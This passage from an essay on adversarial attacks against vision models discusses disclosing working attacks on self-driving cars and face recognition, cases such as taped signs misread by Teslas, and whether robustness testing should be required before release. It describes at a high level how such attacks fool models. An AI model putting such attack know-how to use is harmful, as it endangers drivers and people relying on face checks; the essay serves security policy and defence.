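Disclosure is harder for products than for research models. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all 13 defences before publishing, and all but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked. The researchers then released their code, which endangered nobody because the defences were research models. Publishing a working road patch could endanger drivers until the maker fixes the software, and some older cars can't receive a fix. A tester could publish the claim, the effort spent and the success rate immediately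 but withhold the pattern. This would warn buyers without showing them how to exploit the weakness.

### Should robustness be a condition of release?

The strongest reason to require robustness before release is that some flaws are hard to fix afterwards. Owners of the older Teslas that misread McAfee's taped sign couldn't upgrade the camera. One successful pattern may also work on every car with the same software. Makers have little commercial reason to prevent this, since customers can't see how robust a car is. Carlini and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide that searching for the worst case can also expose rare failures that occur without an attacker.

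The same guide gives two of the best counterarguments. Few people would profit from making self-driving cars crash, and any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause are not serious. If a fleet has 1,000 crashes a year and a more robust network raises that by 2%, the network has to prevent more than 20 crashes caused by attacks each year to be worthwhile, and nobody has yet confirmed one. In face recognition, the recorded frauds relied on stolen photographs, face swaps and injected video, which a more robust matcher wouldn't stop.

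A strict requirement for the network alone might also be impossible to meet. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no existing defence combines proof, practical robustness and scalability. If so, authorities would have to keep every product off the market or test only against attackers too weak to matter in practice.

The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence about the future, because criminals use whatever works. If better checks stop injected video, adversarial disguises may become more attractive, and AI agents could make them cheaper to design. A pass mark is easier to justify for an unattended face-recognition gate than for lane keeping, because impersonators clearly have a motive and the attack on Amazon's face matcher cost only cents. For cars, the evidence supports a compulsory adaptive test with a published result more strongly than it supports a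 particular pass mark.

The two sides disagree less if the test measures harm caused by the whole system. A carmaker could then meet the limit with a map, a second sensor or a monitor that slows the car, without reducing the network's accuracy on ordinary images. Testers would have to know about these backups and attack them too.
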